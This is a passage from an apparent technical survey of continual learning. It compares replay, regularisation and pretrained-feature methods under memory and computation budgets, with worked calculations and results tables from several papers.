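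Their formulas are open to doubt because the number of new examples, n, and of stored ones, s, appear only as the sum n + s. A thousand new examples with 500 stored ones would give the same error as 500 new with 1,000 stored, which is implausible when the tasks need different answers. Their experiment on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence. The error on the newest of 20 tasks rose from 1.01 without a buffer to 1.12 with a 10% buffer and 1.27 with a 50% buffer. *Forget Forgetting* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which a large buffer represents past tasks well and reduces forgetting but weakens the learning signal from new data.

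A network can forget earlier tasks even when it replays all the old data. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (Ding, Xu and Ji, 2026) assumes an unlimited buffer and a sequence of two-class problems. Each input has a signal part, whose direction is specific to the task, and a part that is pure noise. The network has one hidden layer with a cubic activation function. For each new task, it trains on all the data so far, starting from the weights it had after the previous task, so early tasks get more training than late ones.

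In their analysis of whether the network learns task k, each task p up to k contributes

(1 − (p − 1)/k) · α_p³ · A(p, k)

to the useful signal. Here α_p is the strength of task p's signal, and A(p, k) measures how closely its direction matches that of task k. For the fourth task, the first factor is 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for tasks 1 to 4. If the noise accumulated from later tasks outweighs the signal, the network can fall back to near chance on a task it had learned. If later tasks add enough related signal, it can instead master a task it had failed at first. Ding and colleagues therefore recommend putting tasks with a strong signal first.

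Storing all the old data makes the loss the same as in joint training, but the result may still depend on the order in which the data arrived if training continues from old weights. GDumb avoids this by training from scratch. The proof applies to training sets that are very small relative to the size of the inputs, where a network can easily memorise noise. It shows that such forgetting is possible, but not that it is common on ordinary image data.

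### Random features instead of stored examples

GDumb shows how far a buffer alone can go. Prabhu, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations*, removed the buffer and the network as well. Their method, RanDumb, combines an image's pixel values using fixed random weights and takes the sine and cosine of the results. The resulting list of features, φ(x), never changes. RanDumb keeps the mean feature list μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix S, which records how the features vary together. It assigns an image to the class with the smallest value of

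(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the class mean, adjusted so that highly variable features don't dominate. The means and covariances are computed from sums over the examples, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. For this classifier, one pass over a sorted stream gives the same result as training on all the data together.

Prabhu and colleagues tested it with one class per task, a single pass and no task labels. The table shows final accuracy in per cent.

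| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.1 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain replay, 500 images | 84.4 | 40.6 | 12.5 | 5.7 |
| GDumb, 500 images | 91.0 | 50.7 | 8.2 | – |
| PEC, best earlier method without stored images | 92.3 | 58.9 | 26.5 | 14.9 |
| RanDumb | 98.3 | 55.6 | 28.6 | 17.7 |
| Joint training, one pass | 98.3 | 74.2 | 33.0 | 25.3 |

On all four datasets, RanDumb beat every method that used a buffer of 500 images. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that networks trained on such streams learn worse features than random ones, and that the benchmarks may be too restrictive to encourage better learning. Even joint training reached only 33% in a single pass over CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 leaves more room for learned features, since joint training scores almost 19 points higher than RanDumb there.

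They also replaced the random features with those of a frozen pretrained model. On seven image datasets, this version reached 60% to 97% of the accuracy of joint training. Like SimpleCIL, it never changes its features.

### What rehearsal-free methods keep

A method is called rehearsal-free or exemplar-free if it stores no original examples, but it may still store a lot of information derived from them. RanDumb uses 25,000 features, so its covariance matrix has 625 million entries, about four times the number of pixel values in the CIFAR-10 training set. Half of the entries are duplicates, but a fair comparison of memory must still count the rest.

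The data a method keeps also affects privacy. A class mean over thousands of patients reveals little about any one of them, but if a rare disease has only one patient, the mean is that patient's feature list. FETCH (Weißflog et al.) stores compressed features from a frozen encoder instead of images. This saves space, but the buffer still has a separate entry for each image, so a hospital could not treat the original records as fully deleted.

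Generative replay also complies with a ban on stored examples, but the generator may reveal old data. Researchers have recovered individual training images from image generators and passages of training text from language models. If a hospital's generator has memorised a scan, deleting the original still leaves a copy in the model.

An ordinary classifier also retains information about its training data. Two methods in the GDumb comparison, ADI and ARM, synthesise substitute images from the trained network. On Split MNIST, they reached 55.4% and 56.2% without stored images, against 18.8% for naive fine-tuning. These scores show that a network can hold enough information about old data to support replay, but they don't demonstrate a privacy leak, because the synthesised images need not resemble any particular training image. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), language models likewise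 generate their own replay text.

A frozen pretrained encoder can't reveal a hospital's records if it never trained on them. But it gives the learner the benefit of a large amount of earlier data, so the learner's scores aren't directly comparable with those of a network that starts from random weights.

Counting stored examples is therefore a poor test of whether a method protects privacy. For applications with this motive, Farquhar and Gal recommend tracking differential privacy from task to task. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε:

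P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without it)

Differential privacy uses a parameter ε to limit how much adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result. A small ε means that the result reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the data. The guarantee can cover everything the learner passes on, including means, generators and weights. If a patient's records appear in several tasks, the ε values add up in the worst case, so a long sequence needs a stricter limit for each task.

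## A fixed memory budget

A cap on stored images limits replay methods but not methods that store other kinds of data, such as RanDumb, which keeps a huge covariance matrix. A fair comparison needs to count the total bytes of everything the learner carries from one task to the next.

### What to count

The table lists the usual items, with an example of each. The sizes are calculated at four bytes per weight or feature and one byte per pixel value. ResNet32 is a small image network with about 0.46 million weights, often used on CIFAR-100.

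| What the learner keeps | Example | Size | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples | 2,000 CIFAR images | 6.14 MB | nothing, if the total is fixed |
| Copy of an old model | one ResNet32 | 1.85 MB | nothing |
| Importance values and old weights | EWC on ResNet32 | 3.71 MB | tasks, in the original version |
| Class means (prototypes) | 100 classes, 768 features each | 0.31 MB | classes |
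| Prompts | the fixed pool of L2P | 0.18 MB | nothing |
| Adapters (small trainable modules) | MoE-Adapter4CL | 16.4 MB | usually tasks |
| Generator of old data | van de Ven and Tolias's, for Split MNIST | 4.28 MB | nothing |
| Added networks | ten ResNet32s, one per task | 18.5 MB | tasks |

Features can take as much memory as the images they come from. ViT-B/16, a common pretrained image model, turns each image into 768 numbers, which take 3,072 bytes. A CIFAR image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) also takes 3,072 bytes, so storing its features instead saves no memory. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the features take about a fiftieth as much space as the image.

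### Fixed totals, fixed shares and growth

iCaRL keeps a fixed total of images and, like GDumb, divides it equally among the classes seen so far. With 2,000 images on CIFAR-100, a class has up to 200 images after the first ten classes and 20 at the end. Other experimenters fix the amount per class instead, as in a ring buffer. An allowance of 20 images per class also ends at 2,000, but the learner has only 200 old images while it trains on its second task. The two buffers have the same final size, yet the fixed total makes the early stages easier and so tends to raise accuracy averaged over all stages.

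A fixed total can also become an allowance per class if experimenters choose a new total for each dataset. In *A Model or 603 Exemplars*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) store 2,000 images for 100 classes and 20,000 for 1,000 classes, which is 20 per class in both cases. This is a sensible way to keep the difficulty comparable, but it doesn't show how a method would perform with 1,000 classes on a device with room for only 2,000 images.

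Storage that grows with each task is a bigger problem, because its final size depends on how many tasks the experimenter splits the data into. A method that adds one network per task needs 10 networks for CIFAR-100 split into tasks of ten classes, and 20 if each task has five classes.

The original EWC's memory use also grows with each task, because it stores separate importance values and a separate copy of the weights for each old task. Van de Ven and Tolias call this an important limitation, since a lifelong learner's resource use should not rise with the number of tasks. Online EWC, a later version based on Huszár's correction, keeps a single penalty and a running sum of importance values, in which older tasks can gradually count for less.

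The growth of the original EWC comes from how people usually program it. For one weight θ with old values a and b and importances F_A and F_B, the two penalties add up to

½(F_A + F_B)θ² − (F_A·a + F_B·b)θ + constant

The constant has no effect on training, so the program needs to store only two running sums per weight, F_A + F_B and F_A·a + F_B·b, however many tasks there are. This saves memory but does not fix the double counting that Huszár found, because the combined penalty is the same.

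### EWC and iCaRL on Split MNIST

For Split MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias used a network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs. It has 478,410 parameters, which take up about 1.91 MB at four bytes each. Online EWC also stores an importance value and an old weight for each parameter, which takes about 3.83 MB more. That space would hold about 4,880 raw images at 784 bytes each, more than twice the 2,000 images that iCaRL could store in the same study.

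The next table extends the calculation to other methods in the study, showing what each stores during the fifth task in addition to the network it is training. The memory figures are calculated from the published layer sizes, and the accuracies are van de Ven and Tolias's results without task labels.

| Method | What it holds | Memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning without Forgetting | copy of the old network | 1.91 MB | 23.85% |
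| iCaRL | 2,000 images, copy of the old network | 3.48 MB | 94.57% |
| Online EWC | importance values, copy of the old weights | 3.83 MB | 19.96% |
| Generative replay with distillation | generator, copy of the generator, copy of the old network | 10.47 MB | 91.79% |
| EWC, one penalty per task | four sets of importance values and old weights | 15.31 MB | 20.01% |

iCaRL needs the old network because it trains the new one to reproduce the old one's answers. Its images take only 1.57 MB, so a cap on stored images would miss more than half of what it holds. A programmer could also run the old network once over the 14,000 or so images in use, store its eight outputs for each and delete the copy. The outputs take about 0.45 MB, which would cut iCaRL's total to about 2 MB. The memory a method needs thus depends partly on the program, and a comparison should state which version it counted.

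Generative replay needs memory for a generator, but the generator does not have to grow with the amount of old data. On the class-incremental version of Permuted MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias found that generative replay with distillation scored higher than even replay of 50,000 stored images. Those images take about 51 MB, while the generator takes about 17 MB, or about 43 MB including the copies it needs in training. Handwritten digits are easy to generate, however, so the comparison may not hold for photographs.

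### Converting a saved network into images

Some methods avoid forgetting by keeping old networks. DER (dynamically expandable representation, not the dark experience replay of Buzzega and colleagues) trains a new network for each task, freezes the earlier ones and classifies using the combined features of all of them. It also stores 2,000 images. Researchers have compared it with methods that store the same number of images but only one network.

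Zhou and colleagues made the totals equal by converting saved networks into images. A ResNet32 has 463,504 parameters at four bytes each, and a CIFAR image takes 3,072 bytes, so

463,504 × 4 / 3,072 ≈ 603 images

A ResNet18 takes up as much memory as 297 photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. In the ten-task CIFAR-100 test, DER's ten networks and 2,000 images take up 23.5 MB (here and below, Zhou and colleagues count 1,048,576 bytes as 1 MB). The replay methods were given the same amount of memory, enough for one network and 7,431 images.

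With the extra images, iCaRL's average accuracy rose from 62% to 70%, and DER's lead shrank to about one percentage point. The table gives final accuracy in per cent when total memory is equal. Its second column gives the calculated number of images that fit in the memory used by one saved network, as a share of the training images in a later task. WA was the most accurate of the three replay methods in every row.

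| Sequence | Worth of one network | DER | WA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten tasks of 100 classes | 0.2% | 58.30 | 43.23 |
| ImageNet subset, 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | 5% | 70.26 | 57.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then five tasks of 10 | 12% | 62.48 | 60.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ten tasks of 10 | 12% | 60.26 | 59.26 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes, then ten tasks of 5 | 24% | 59.84 | 60.49 |
| CIFAR-100, twenty tasks of 5 | 24% | 57.34 | 61.00 |

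DER's advantage shrinks as this share rises. In the last row, each network it saves takes as much memory as a quarter of a task's data, and DER performs worse than all three replay methods. On full ImageNet, the memory for one network would hold only 297 of some 128,000 images, which hardly improves replay. Six sequences can't prove that this share is the cause, since the ImageNet tests also use larger networks and images. But it is a plausible reason why the same method does well on one dataset and poorly on another, and it means that a ranking from small images doesn't carry over to large ones.

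Which methods do best also depends on the size of the budget. At 7.6 MB, enough for one ResNet32 and 2,000 images, DER has room for only ten very small networks with two convolutional layers each, and the replay methods do better. By 12.4 MB, the methods that save networks have overtaken them. Zhou and colleagues had to shrink DER's networks to fit the small budget, so part of its weakness there comes from using poorer networks rather than from saving networks.

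"A Model or 603 Exemplars" recommends testing every method at several memory budgets and comparing the areas under their accuracy-memory curves. It also proposes a compromise, MEMO, which shares the network's early layers among all tasks and adds only a new final block for each. On ten-task CIFAR-100, this frees enough memory for 1,312 more images than DER can store, and MEMO's final accuracy was 61.98%. MEMO beat DER in every row of the paper's results table except full ImageNet.

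Matching methods' total memory at the end of the sequence still favours replay early on. The twenty-task test allows a buffer of 13,466 images, enough to hold every training image of the first 25 classes. A replay method given the whole buffer from the start could therefore train on all the old data for the first five tasks, while DER has saved only a few networks. This advantage affects average accuracy over the stages but has little effect on final accuracy.

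The accounting also leaves out the copy of the old network that iCaRL and WA use for distillation. Both get as many images as plain replay, which needs no such copy. Counting the copy would remove 603 images from each method's buffer, which matters little out of 7,431 but would be 30% of the buffer at the smallest budget.

### LibContinual's unified budget

Li and colleagues extended this kind of accounting to many more methods in LibContinual. They sort what methods store into five types:

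- images
- features, including stored gradients
- models, meaning copies of earlier networks
- parameters, such as adapters added for new tasks
- prompts

A method can belong to more than one type. WA, for example, stores both images and an earlier model. The budget is the total extra memory, in megabytes, beyond the backbone, the main network that turns images into features. Li and colleagues varied this budget on four image datasets. Some methods cannot use additional memory, so they appear at only one fixed size.

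Among methods that train a network from scratch, replay gained most from extra memory. iCaRL's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% at 4 MB to 91.44% at 100 MB, while WA reached only 82.28% with nearly as much memory. EWC and Learning without Forgetting used little memory and had the lowest accuracy. The whole CIFAR-10 training set takes only about 154 MB, so at 100 MB iCaRL can store more than 60% of it. Results at that budget therefore reflect joint training more than learning with limited memory.

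Methods built on pretrained models did best at small budgets. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.59% accuracy with 16.0 MB, and CodaPrompt, which combines learned prompts, reached 83.78% with 15.7 MB. More memory improved accuracy only slightly. On Tiny ImageNet, RanPAC went from 88.33% at 16.0 MB to 89.55% at 439 MB. L2P did worst in this group. Li and colleagues report that it used more than 440 MB on every dataset and was less accurate than CodaPrompt.

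L2P's position is doubtful because the published figures are inconsistent. In a worked example, Li and colleagues put its total at 0.49 million bytes, but their own count of 46,080 prompt values, at four bytes each, comes to 0.18 million bytes, about the space of 60 CIFAR images. Neither is close to 440 MB. The 440 MB figure may include most or all of a pretrained backbone. If so, L2P lost on memory because the comparison counted something the budget was supposed to exclude.

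The worked example also counts backbones inconsistently. For iCaRL, it includes 6.14 MB of images, 1.89 MB for the old network and another 1.89 MB for the network in training, for a total of 9.93 MB. For MoE-Adapter4CL, it includes 16.42 MB of adapters but not the pretrained model they attach to. The memory count therefore includes a network trained from scratch but omits a much larger pretrained one.

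### Buffer sizes in 2026

Many researchers still fix only the number of stored examples. In *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation*, Ullah, Seo and Kim (2026) train a network to outline parts of the heart on three ultrasound datasets in turn. They let every replay method store 1,800 images, but acknowledge that the storage each example needs depends on the method.

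Their own method stores more per example than plain replay. Besides the image and the expert's outline, it keeps the outline the network produced when it first learned the image, 512 features and a few summary statistics. Training later gives more weight to the replayed images on which the network's responses have changed most. At one byte per pixel, a 256 × 256 image and its outline take 131,072 bytes, and the additional data takes about 67,600 more. Plain replay with the same memory could therefore hold about 2,730 images instead of 1,800.

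The method's average Dice score, which measures overlap with the expert's outline from 0 to 1, was 0.8784, against 0.8718 for a version that stored the same number of images without the record. It is unclear whether the 0.0066 lead would hold if that version stored another 930 images. The outlines distinguish only four kinds of pixel, so they can be compressed to two bits per pixel, and the extra record then adds about 23% to storage instead of 52%.

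Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) also vary the buffer size in *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom*. Their network learns by local rules modelled on the cortex and replays old examples while it processes new ones. They compare it on Split MNIST, without task labels, with ordinary replay and with DER++ (Buzzega and colleagues), which stores the old network's output scores with each image. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

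| Images in the buffer | Local-rule network | DER++ | Ordinary replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83.0 | 77.1 | 68.5 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.5 | 88.8 |
| 5,000 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

A study that tested only one of these buffer sizes would have reported a clear win, a tie or a loss for the new method, depending on the size. The count also omits some of what the methods store. DER++ keeps ten scores per image, which adds about 5%. The local-rule network learns a second set of weights to carry errors backwards through its layers. Stored in full, these weights take about 0.53 MB, as much as 680 images and more than three times the memory of the images in the smallest buffer. If DER++ used that memory for extra images, its smallest buffer would hold nearly 900, and its accuracy would probably be close to the 91.5% it reached with 1,000.

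### Does a pretrained backbone count?

ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, or 344 MB at four bytes each. The entire CIFAR-100 training set takes 154 MB. If the backbone counted toward the budget, every method that uses it would need far more memory than a learner that stores all the data.

Li and colleagues leave the backbone out of the memory total because methods use backbones of different sizes, which would make their totals hard to compare. This works when every method starts from the same frozen model, since the backbone then adds the same amount of memory to each total. It can also be right for a server where many applications share one frozen model. That argument does not apply to a method that changes the backbone's weights, because the method needs its own copy.

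A pretrained backbone takes up memory on a device such as a rover, so a comparison between a pretrained model and a small network trained from scratch should report total memory with and without the backbone. The total without it shows how much memory continual learning adds to an existing system, and the total with it shows whether the system fits on the device. A company with cheap disks may care about neither and want a limit on computation instead.

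### Precision, compression and working memory

The number of images that take up as much memory as one network depends on how both are stored. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 603 images for a ResNet32 assumes four-byte weights and one-byte pixel values. With two-byte weights, a common format for pretrained models, the figure falls to 301. With four-byte weights and four-byte pixel values, which much training software uses once it has loaded the images, it is 150. Measured in images, a method that saves networks therefore uses four times as much memory under Zhou and colleagues' assumptions as it does when pixel values also take four bytes.

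Compression strengthens the case for storing images. The standard compressed file of MNIST's 60,000 training images is about 9.9 MB, or 165 bytes per image, against 784 bytes uncompressed. At that rate, the extra values that online EWC keeps for van de Ven and Tolias's network take up as much memory as about 23,000 images. Photographs shrink considerably if a small loss of quality is acceptable. Importance values and old weights can also be stored at lower precision, but this may affect accuracy, so experimenters need to repeat the test with the reduced values.

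Memory during training is harder to cap because it includes more than the learner keeps afterwards. Adam stores two running averages for every weight, and training also needs a gradient for each. For van de Ven and Tolias's generator, these add about 12.8 MB to the 10.47 MB in the table above. This extra memory can reverse a comparison between methods. DER++ uses Adam, while Zhang and colleagues' local-rule network uses a simpler optimiser that stores one value per weight. On a network of that size, Adam's second value per weight takes about 2.1 MB, which is more than the local-rule network needs for its backward weights and their optimiser values.

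The current task's own data often takes up the most memory. In Split MNIST, a learner that makes several passes over a task has to hold about 12,000 new images, or 9.4 MB, six times as much as iCaRL's buffer. A limit on old data alone does not count this memory. A device with room for only 2,000 images could not run the experiment as published unless it learned from the new images as they arrived.

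## A limit on computation

A cap on memory does not limit training time. GDumb, from earlier work led by Prabhu, made 512 passes over its buffer. In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) argue that most benchmarks limit the wrong resource, because storing old data costs a company very little but training on them costs a lot.

### What storage and training cost

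Prabhu and colleagues calculate that storing all of CLEAR, Lin and colleagues' dataset of dated Flickr photographs, costs no more than 6 cents a month at Google's price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. In their appendix, they give the cost as 2 cents. One run of a continual learning method on CLEAR takes about 300,000 iterations, each of which updates the weights on one batch of images. The run costs about 100 dollars on a graphics processor rented at 3 dollars an hour.

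Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues (2023) apply the same price list to ImageNet in *Continual Learning*. Storing the dataset costs 66 cents a month, and one training run costs 500 dollars, as much as 63 years of storage.

Few researchers had designed their tests around these prices. Verwimp and colleagues examined 77 continual learning papers from four large conferences in 2022 and 2023. All but three limited the number of stored examples, and more than half did not mention how much computation their methods used.

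The price argument weakens once a company trains sparingly. Prabhu and colleagues built two benchmarks for their own tightly limited experiments. At the same prices, the larger one, at 400 gigabytes, costs 10 dollars a month to store, and a full training run on it costs 35 dollars. Both sums are small, but training costs only three and a half times as much as a month of storage, compared with well over a thousand times for CLEAR. Cheap storage is a good reason to abandon buffers of a few hundred images, but a weaker reason to ignore storage altogether, since the company pays for it every month and four months of storage would cost more than the training.

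### Four hundred iterations per step

In Prabhu and colleagues' protocol, the learner may keep every image but has a fixed number of training iterations at each step of the stream. Their main dataset, ImageNet2K, combines the 1,000 classes of the usual ImageNet collection with 1,000 others. The learner starts with a network trained on the 1.2 million images of the usual classes, and has those images in storage. The other 1.2 million images arrive in 20 steps of 60,000.

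At each step the learner may run 400 iterations on batches of 1,500 images, so it processes 400 × 1,500 = 600,000 images. After the fifth step it has stored 1,200,000 + 5 × 60,000 = 1,500,000 images. The budget therefore covers

600,000 / 1,500,000 = 0.4

of one pass over the stored data. By the last step, with 2.4 million images in storage, it covers a quarter of a pass. The limit on computation thus also limits replay, although the learner never deletes anything.

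A second dataset has 580,000 landmark photographs ordered by date, with 29,000 arriving at each step. The budget here is 100 iterations per step, or 150,000 images. That allows about five passes over the data available at the first step and about a quarter of a pass over the data available at the last.

The baseline fills each batch with equal numbers of images from every class seen so far and trains on them with the ordinary loss. Prabhu and colleagues call it "Naive", but "balanced replay" is a clearer name because, unlike naive fine-tuning, it replays old data.

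Other methods do more work per iteration, so the protocol allows them fewer iterations. Distillation methods, which must also pass every batch through the old network, get 267 iterations instead of 400. Some sampling methods pass three times as many images through the network as they train on, to select those that look most useful. They get 200 iterations.

These conversions are inconsistent. An iteration consists of a forward pass, which computes the predictions, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients. Prabhu and colleagues state that a forward pass takes half as much computation as a backward pass, which makes it a third of an iteration. They use a third for the sampling methods, but for distillation they count the old network's forward pass as half an iteration. If they had counted it as a third, distillation would have been given 300 iterations, 12% more than it got.

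### Balanced replay against costlier methods

The table shows the average accuracy, in per cent, over the 20 steps of balanced replay and of one of the best distillation methods, which penalises the squared difference between the old and new networks' outputs.

| Stream | Balanced replay | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet2K, new images in random order | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| ImageNet2K, new classes in groups | 64.9 | 64.0 |
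| Landmarks, in order of date | 35.7 | 26.4 |

On ImageNet2K the methods differ by about one point, and the missing iterations might account for that. On the landmarks the gap is more than nine points, which is probably too large for eight more iterations per step to close.

Prabhu and colleagues then varied the training budget on the landmark dataset. Distillation finished 11.41 points behind balanced replay with 40 iterations per step and 3.85 points behind with 400, which allows roughly one full pass over the stored data at the last step. Because the gap shrinks with more training, they attribute distillation's failure to the shortage of computation, though balanced replay stayed ahead even with 1,200 iterations.

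Prabhu and colleagues also split the landmark stream into 50 and 200 steps while keeping the total amount of training the same. Balanced replay had 40 iterations per step with 50 steps and 10 with 200, while distillation had 27 and 7. Balanced replay again beat every distillation method, but in the GDumb comparison the ranking changed when classes arrived in smaller groups. They attribute the difference to the budget, because the GDumb comparison did not hold total training constant as the number of steps grew.

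Other additions to replay did no better. Sampling methods that needed heavy computation were clearly worse than picking images at random. Training only on the newest images made the network forget the original ImageNet classes completely. Several corrections to the output layer, including those of BiC and WA, did not consistently beat balanced replay.

These experiments test the methods under conditions they weren't designed for. Distillation is mainly a substitute for old data, and here the learner has all the old data. The results therefore show that a company with full archives should use its limited computation for plain replay. They don't show how distillation would compare if the learner had limited computation and could keep only 20 images per class.

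A limited budget can also favour training less of the network. Prabhu and colleagues froze everything except the last layer, and because each iteration then took much less computation, they allowed three times as many. On the landmarks, this finished 23.73 points behind full training when the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, but only 9.45 points behind when it had also been pretrained on about a billion Instagram photographs. With the Instagram pretraining, last-layer training also beat full training of the ImageNet-only network by 8.08 points on average. No budget counted the Instagram training, so a cap on computation raises the same question about pretrained models as a cap on memory.

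### Streams that do not wait

A budget per step assumes that the next data arrive only after training ends. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. Its example is a system that checks Twitter posts for hate speech, at 350,000 posts a minute. If the system needs ten minutes to train on one minute's posts, about 3.1 million more accumulate during training, and the system has to judge them with an outdated model.

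Ghunaim and colleagues simulate this on CLOC, a stream of 39 million dated photographs in which the model predicts which of 712 regions each picture was taken in. At every step, 128 photographs arrive. The model first predicts their locations, which gives the score, and then receives the correct answers for training. Plain replay makes one update on these 128 images and 128 stored ones, and they set the speed of the stream so that plain replay just keeps up. A method that needs k times as much computation completes one update every k steps. Until then, the old model makes the predictions, and the k − 1 batches that arrive in between are never used for training.

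The table gives each method's cost relative to plain replay and its average accuracy in per cent with two buffer sizes.

| Method | What it adds to plain replay | Cost | 10,000 images | 40,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | – | 1 | 18.09 | 20.27 |
| ACE | a different loss for new and stored images | 1 | 17.53 | 19.42 |
| Learning without Forgetting | distillation | 4/3 | 16.87 | 18.69 |
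| Riemannian walk | penalty on weight changes | 2 | 14.60 | 16.07 |
| MIR | search for the most endangered stored images | 5/2 | 11.37 | 11.89 |
| PoLRS | three copies of the network, to set the learning rate | 3 | 12.40 | 13.59 |
| GSS | selection of varied images for the buffer | 6 | 8.01 | 9.10 |

Methods that need more computation are almost always less accurate. The method that needed the most scored eleven points below plain replay. Quadrupling the buffer raised plain replay's accuracy by about two points. PoLRS was designed for this dataset but was still less accurate than the much older Learning without Forgetting.

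The slow methods might have lost only because they trained on fewer photographs. To check, Ghunaim and colleagues made plain replay skip as many batches as each slow method did and use the time for further updates. Plain replay still outperformed the slow methods, by up to 3.5 points.

They also slowed the stream until each expensive method could train on everything, which is equivalent to buying faster hardware. Riemannian walk then beat plain replay, but plain replay was using only half of the time available at each step. When it used the other half for more updates, it was far ahead again. With equal computation, it beat PoLRS by 9.5 points, MIR by 11 and GSS by 17.

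Accuracy here is measured on the next photographs in the stream, so it favours models that adapt quickly and is a poor measure of whether they still recognise places from years earlier. Ghunaim and colleagues also chose the stream's speed so that plain replay had no delay. On a faster stream, plain replay would skip data too.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, put the same trade-off into a theoretical bound on the model's error. They call the number of examples a model can train on per unit of time its throughput, v_m. If the stream delivers v_s examples per unit of time and task t lasts for a time Δ_t, the model trains on min(v_s, v_m) · Δ_t of them. One term of the bound is

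λK² / (min(v_s, v_m) · Δ_t)

where K is the largest possible loss and λ is a positive constant. If a stream delivers 1,000 images a second and the model can train on 400, a method that doubles the work per image halves the throughput to 200 and doubles this term. The method has to lower the error on the training data enough to make up for it. Once the model is faster than the stream, further speed doesn't reduce the term. An upper bound can't predict how much accuracy a slow method will lose, though it explains why the loss depends on the stream as well as the method.

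Wang and colleagues removed forgetting as a factor by mixing all the classes at random, so that the stream had no separate tasks. The network saw each image once. On CIFAR-100, a network that started from random weights stayed below 10% accuracy. Adding replay, distillation and a loss that groups similar images raised this to about 20% but slowed training. On CIFAR-10, repeating the ordinary update for as long as those techniques took did about as well. A method can thus score better on a continual learning benchmark because it trains more, without protecting old knowledge any better.

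### Counting the work

Researchers usually report the training time of a method's most accurate version. Farquhar and Gal instead ran each method with many settings on single-head Split MNIST and plotted accuracy against the minutes each run took. They varied the length of training for both generative replay and variational continual learning, and for generative replay they also varied the number of artificial images per class.

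Variational continual learning with stored samples took about 7 minutes. Generative replay took 52 minutes, 34 of them for training the image generators, and reached 96% accuracy. With a third of the artificial images and much less training, it took 10 minutes and reached 90%, which was more accurate than variational continual learning at any setting. Reporting only the 52-minute version would have made generative replay look seven times slower than variational continual learning, even though the 10-minute version was already more accurate.

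With separate heads, which made all of Farquhar and Gal's methods accurate, variational continual learning was faster than generative replay. The trade-off between time and accuracy therefore depends on the other constraints, and it also depends on scale. Farquhar and Gal expect the computation needed for regularisation to scale poorly with the size of the network, and that needed for generative replay to scale poorly with the complexity of the data and the number of tasks.

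How much computation a program does in a minute depends on the hardware and on how efficient the code is. Prabhu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting iterations, which works as long as every method uses the same network. Verwimp and colleagues point out that neither iterations nor passes through the network capture differences in architecture. Counting a model's parameters doesn't capture how long it trains. Verwimp and colleagues consider floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications) a promising unit but sometimes hard to measure accurately. Ghunaim and colleagues measured computation in these operations and checked the results by counting passes.

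Some recent work counts only the images that go through a backward pass. Lefebvre, Duffner and Lefort (2026), in *CLIMB*, study networks that learn from unlabelled images in a single pass over the stream. They adopt a measure that Cignoni and colleagues had proposed in 2025, cumulative backward passes:

CBP = views × steps × batch size

Each image enters training in two altered versions, or views. A batch consists of 10 new images and 128 stored ones, and the network makes three updates for every 10 new images. The published total for CIFAR-100 implies about 45,000 training images, so the network makes 3 × 45,000 / 10 = 13,500 updates, and

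2 × 13,500 × 138 ≈ 3.7 million.

For a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the budget is 9.5 million backward passes. Every method may also store at most 2,500 images. Over the CIFAR-100 run, the learner draws stored images about 1.7 million times, or nearly 700 times for each place in the buffer. A "single pass" over the stream can therefore repeat stored images many times, and counting backward passes shows this repetition.

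Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a comparison has to control memory and computation together, because more stored examples make replay more varied and more updates make better use of that variety. They illustrate the problem with an earlier method, PCMC, which alternates learning from the stream with "sleep" phases of 200 passes over its whole memory. Because the memory has no upper limit, nobody can say in advance how much computation the method will need.

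Counting backward passes leaves out work that needs only a forward pass. CLIMB sends the replayed images through a slowly changing copy of its network and trains the main network to stay close to the copy's outputs. Under the rule that a forward pass is a third of an iteration, this adds at most about 30% to the computation, and the measure counts none of this extra work. On CIFAR-100 with 20 tasks, CLIMB finished at 44.09% and MinRed, which has no such copy, at 43.89%, so CLIMB may have needed more computation for nearly the same result. On the ImageNet subset, CLIMB's lead of almost ten points is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

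The charge for distillation shows how much the unit matters. One update with distillation costs as much as

- 1.5 plain updates in the protocol of Prabhu and colleagues
- 1.33 plain updates in that of Ghunaim and colleagues
- 1 plain update if the experimenter counts only backward passes.

With a budget of 400 plain updates, the same method would get 267, 300 or 400 updates, depending on how its passes are counted. Anyone who publishes a compute budget therefore needs to state how much each kind of pass counts toward it, and preferably the running time too.

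### With ample memory, new tasks become harder

If a company keeps most of its old data but lacks the computing power to retrain from scratch, forgetting may no longer be its main problem. *Forget Forgetting* examines this case with two image datasets of 100 classes, CIFAR-100 and a subset of ImageNet, each split into ten tasks of ten classes. The buffer ranges from 20 images per class, the usual number, to all 500 on CIFAR-100. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on CIFAR-100 without task labels.

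| Method | 20 per class | 80 per class | 200 per class | 400 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 48.63 | 63.78 | 71.60 | 75.71 |
| WA | 61.32 | 66.19 | 71.42 | 73.83 |
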